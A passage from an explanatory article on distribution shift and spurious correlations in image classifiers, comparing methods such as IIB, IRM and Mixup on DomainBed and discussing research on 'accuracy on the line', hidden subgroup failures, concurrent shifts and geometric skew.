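IIB, which combines an invariance penalty with a compressed representation, was tested on both planted and unplanted shifts. It beat ERM by 63 points on the ten classes of coloured digits, but raised average accuracy over the seven DomainBed datasets only from 63.2% to 64.9%. The table gives accuracy in per cent as reported by Li, Shen and colleagues, who used leave-one-domain-out validation. Mixup, the fourth method shown, trains on blends of pairs of images and has no invariance penalty.

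| Dataset | What differs between environments | ERM | IRM | Mixup | IIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | How colour relates to the label | 36.7 | 40.3 | 33.4 | 39.9 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digit | 97.7 | 97.0 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| VLCS | Photo collection | 77.2 | 76.3 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| PACS | Photo, painting, cartoon or sketch | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.2 | 83.9 |
| OfficeHome | Style of image | 65.7 | 64.3 | 67.0 | 68.6 |
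| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 41.4 | 41.2 | 48.7 | 45.8 |
| DomainNet | Style of image | 40.6 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| Average | | 63.2 | 62.0 | 63.8 | 64.9 |

One explanation is that most of these datasets contain no strong cue whose correlation with the label reverses, so a method designed to remove such cues has little to remove. Sketches and rotated digits, for example, mainly look unfamiliar rather than containing misleading cues.

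But this can't be the whole explanation, because IIB gained only 3.2 points on Colored MNIST, where the cue is planted and does reverse. None of the 14 methods compared reached 50% there, which is the score for guessing. Part of the reason is probably that the digit is a weaker predictor in Colored MNIST. The labels in the ten-class task are almost all correct, so the digit predicts them very well, whereas in Colored MNIST colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does. Both IIB's objective and the selection rule favour the better predictor. Success with one planted cue therefore doesn't guarantee success even with a similar cue under different conditions.

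On Terra Incognita, IIB beat ERM by 4.4 points, but Mixup beat ERM by 7.3. Li, Shen and colleagues suggest that the information bottleneck removes noise from spurious features on the larger datasets. They measured only accuracy on those datasets, so the gain could equally come from handling unfamiliar images better. IIB's average was 0.9 points above the next best, and its uncertainty on a single dataset was as large as 2.3.

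Other comparisons have found a similar difference between artificial and natural shifts. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* cites WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets on which accuracy still drops sharply, even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks. *ODP-Bench* (2025) used 29 datasets to test ten methods of estimating a model's accuracy on shifted data. The methods worked on synthetic corruptions, such as added noise, but not well on natural shifts.

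### When familiar and shifted accuracy rise together

Researchers have mostly found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy on shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on familiar and shifted test sets, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, after a standard rescaling, the models lay close to a rising straight line. This pattern, which became known as "accuracy on the line", held across architectures, settings, training set sizes and training times, though it was weaker for Camelyon17. Many took it as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, because if models commonly relied on cues that reverse, the models that exploited those cues best should do best on familiar data and worst on shifted data.

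Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, that the rising line shows the benchmarks don't contain the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition in words, which is that the spurious correlation must reverse or its signal must become weak enough relative to its noise.

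The earlier example with a noisy invariant feature (standard deviation 1) and a noisier cue (standard deviation 2) shows what "weak enough" means. The table shows what happens when the cue's average strength, which is 1 in training, changes at test time.

| Cue's strength at test time | Invariant feature alone | Classifier that also uses the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 86.8% |
| 0.6 | 84.1% | 84.8% |
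| 0.47 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 81.4% |
| −1 | 84.1% | 74.9% |

At a strength of 0.6, the correlation has shifted considerably, but a benchmark would still rank the classifier that uses the cue above the one that ignores it. The ranking reverses only when the strength falls below about 0.47.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most of the leading datasets they examined still show accuracy on the line. They list the few that don't, and suggest looking for datasets where an outside event, such as a pandemic, changed the correlations. According to Stanford HAI, they also advise against averaging results over datasets, since an average can hide the few where reliance on a cue does harm.

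#### The choice of models affects the line

A benchmark can contain a reversed cue and still produce a rising line, because the line's slope also depends on how the compared models differ. In the example above, suppose three models read the invariant feature with noise of standard deviation 2, 1 and 0.5. If each model weights the cue in the best way for the training data, they score 76%, 87% and 98% on familiar data, and 50%, 75% and 97% when the cue reverses completely. The two accuracies rise together even though every model uses a cue that now points the wrong way. The trade-off appears only among models that read the invariant feature equally well but rely on the cue to different degrees.

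Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), found such trade-offs by comparing more similar models. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random starting points, froze everything but the last layer, and refitted that layer for one to ten passes over the data. For nearly all the networks, accuracy on the unfamiliar hospital tended to fall as accuracy on familiar slides rose. Accuracy on familiar slides varied little, so they also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty that pushed them to use different features. These covered a wider range of accuracies and clearly showed the falling trend, along with a rising one.

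When they pooled all ten networks and kept only the layers trained for ten passes, the falling trend vanished. The points formed a vertical line because the models had similar accuracy on familiar data but widely varying accuracy on the new hospital. Earlier researchers had said falling trends were absent because the shifts in benchmarks were mild. Teney and colleagues argue that a biased choice of models can also explain it.

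They found falling trends in four of five further datasets. These included Waterbirds, whose cue is planted, and a collection of research abstracts, which models sorted into 172 subject categories after training on abstracts from a different period. The trade-off on the abstracts need not involve a spurious feature, because some of the training methods they compared change how often a model predicts each category, and categories can become more or less common over time. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, treat such a change in class proportions as a separate cause of distribution shift.

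Whatever its cause, this trade-off means that choosing models by their accuracy on familiar data can discard the ones that do best on shifted data.

#### Failures hidden inside a rising average

Another reply is that the rising line holds for the test data overall but not for every part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for subsets on which the line falls. For each dataset they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which test examples each one classified correctly. An optimisation procedure then picked a subset of a given size to minimise the correlation between familiar accuracy and accuracy on the subset. They measured the final correlation on models not used to choose the subset.

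The table gives the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Full shifted test set | Subset with a falling line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
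| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

In the X-ray task, models decide whether an image shows any abnormal finding, and the test images come from a hospital system absent from training. The correlation was 0.86 over all the test images and −0.60 on the subset. Images without a finding made up 38% and 39% of the two sets, respectively, so class proportions can't explain the difference. The subset had a higher proportion of patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

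On Terra Incognita, the correlation was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images. The subset included half-hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the remaining images, such as centred bobcats in daylight, resembled the training data. On PACS, only a small subset showed a negative correlation. The PACS test images are sketches, which may be more unfamiliar than misleading.

The procedure searches for falling lines, so finding some isn't surprising, but several checks make it unlikely that they are accidents of the search. Random subsets still showed the rising line, and the results held when the search and the final measurement used models with different architectures.

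Wrong labels are harder to rule out. A model that correctly classifies a mislabelled image gets marked wrong, so accuracy on such images can fall as models improve. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues checked the images that models misclassified most often and found a correlation near zero. But if almost every model gets an image wrong, there is little variation to correlate, so this check doesn't exclude wrong labels among the images that only some models miss. The procedure also doesn't identify the cue. The original datasets don't record which spurious correlations they contain, and when the researchers used AI models to describe how the selected images differed from the rest, the descriptions were inconsistent.

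They also discuss the view that a correlation isn't spurious if it still helps on average in new data. They reply that the same historical bias, such as the link between gender and occupation, can be present in both the training and the test data. A model that relies on it then scores well on average but does worse for people who don't fit the correlation. Both views are partly right, because whether a correlation is invariant depends on which environments are considered.

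The first paper by Salaudeen and his colleagues describes benchmarks without harmful shifts, and the second finds harmful shifts inside those benchmarks. These findings can both hold if the cue hurts on some examples but helps on enough of the others to keep the average rising.

### Several shifts at once

Real datasets rarely contain only one kind of shift. iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, combines unfamiliar camera locations with very uneven numbers of pictures per species. The satellite images in fMoW differ in both time and region. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested 26 methods on such combinations, training more than 100,000 models.

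They used datasets in which every image has several labelled attributes, such as shape, colour and size, and made one attribute the label. They then selected training images to create three kinds of shift:

- a spurious correlation, such as every square being red;
- scarcity, where some values are rare in training;
- unseen values, such as no blue images at all.

Assigning these to different attributes produced combinations of two or three. In the test data, all attribute values were equally common and independent of each other, so a spurious cue became uninformative but did not reverse.

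Combined shifts usually lowered accuracy more than single ones, but the effects didn't simply add up. When a hard shift occurred together with easier ones, the combination was not much harder than the hard shift alone. This complicates diagnosis, because removing a spurious cue may barely change the total loss of accuracy if the shift to unfamiliar inputs is the harder one.

Simple augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images, gave the best results overall, ahead of more specialised methods. Methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others. *OoD-Bench* had found more of a trade-off between kinds of shift. The two studies compared different sets of methods, which may explain some of the disagreement.

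The study provides less evidence about uncontrolled data than its size suggests, because in 165 of its 168 pairs of training and test sets, the researchers arranged the shift by selecting images. Only the pairs from iWildCam, fMoW and Camelyon17 have shifts that nobody arranged.

#### Large pretrained models

Jeon and colleagues also tested vision-language models, including CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o, all released by 2024. Such models learn from large collections of images and text and can classify pictures without further training. The models did well on simple datasets, even with distribution shifts, but much worse on complex real-world ones. Poor accuracy on tumour slides may reflect a lack of medical knowledge, so these results don't measure reliance on a background or any other cue.

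Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models on the subsets where ordinary models had shown a falling line. The line rose for the vision-language models on all five datasets reported, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness. The models had not trained specifically on either the "familiar" or the "shifted" images, so both could be equally new to them. Alternatively, both could have been in their training data, since many of these datasets are public.

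In either case, the distinction between familiar and shifted data no longer applies to these models. Measuring their reliance on backgrounds would require a different kind of test, such as the one by Xiao and colleagues, who kept the object and swapped the background. That test compares a model's answers on two versions of the same image, so researchers can use it without knowing what the model was trained on.

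### Why geometric skew is hard to measure here

None of these comparisons measures geometric skew. The ratio k compares the norm needed to fit the minority group with the norm needed to fit the whole training set, using invariant features alone, so researchers must isolate those features first. Where Nagarajan and colleagues planted a cue, they could compute both norms on the original data, before they added it. Camelyon17 has no such earlier version, because a hospital's staining and scanning affect every pixel, including those that show the tumour.

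Leaving the cue in the data gives the wrong k. In the earlier example with a minority point at (5, −2), k was 0.2. If both norms are computed from the invariant feature and the cue together, the norm for all the data falls from 1 to 0.47, because the classifier can now use the cue, while the norm for the minority falls only from 0.2 to 0.19. k rises to 0.39, so the skew looks much smaller than it is. Removing too much is also a problem. If an attempt to erase the staining also erases part of the tumour, the remaining features need a larger norm to separate the classes, or can't separate them at all, in which case k is undefined.

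Dividing the examples into majority and minority groups requires knowing the cue, and few natural datasets record it. A single mislabelled image among thousands can also sharply raise the norm needed to fit the training set, which makes k small for a reason unrelated to the cue.

The theory's premise that the norm grows with sample size is itself uncertain in natural photographs. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this growth in CIFAR-10 images without a planted cue. But those images also contain backgrounds, so the growth they measured is for all the features in the pictures, not only the invariant ones.

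When the cue is known, as with chest tubes, an indirect test for geometric skew could avoid isolating the invariant features. One model would train with extra copies of the existing X-rays of collapsed lungs without a tube, and another with the same number of new ones. As in the earlier copying experiments, the copies would change only the statistical skew, whereas new X-rays can also reduce geometric skew. If the new X-rays helped much more than the copies, geometric skew would be one possible reason. Another would be that they gave the model more examples of untreated collapsed lungs, so the test would need a third model, trained with the same number of new X-rays of collapsed lungs with a tube.
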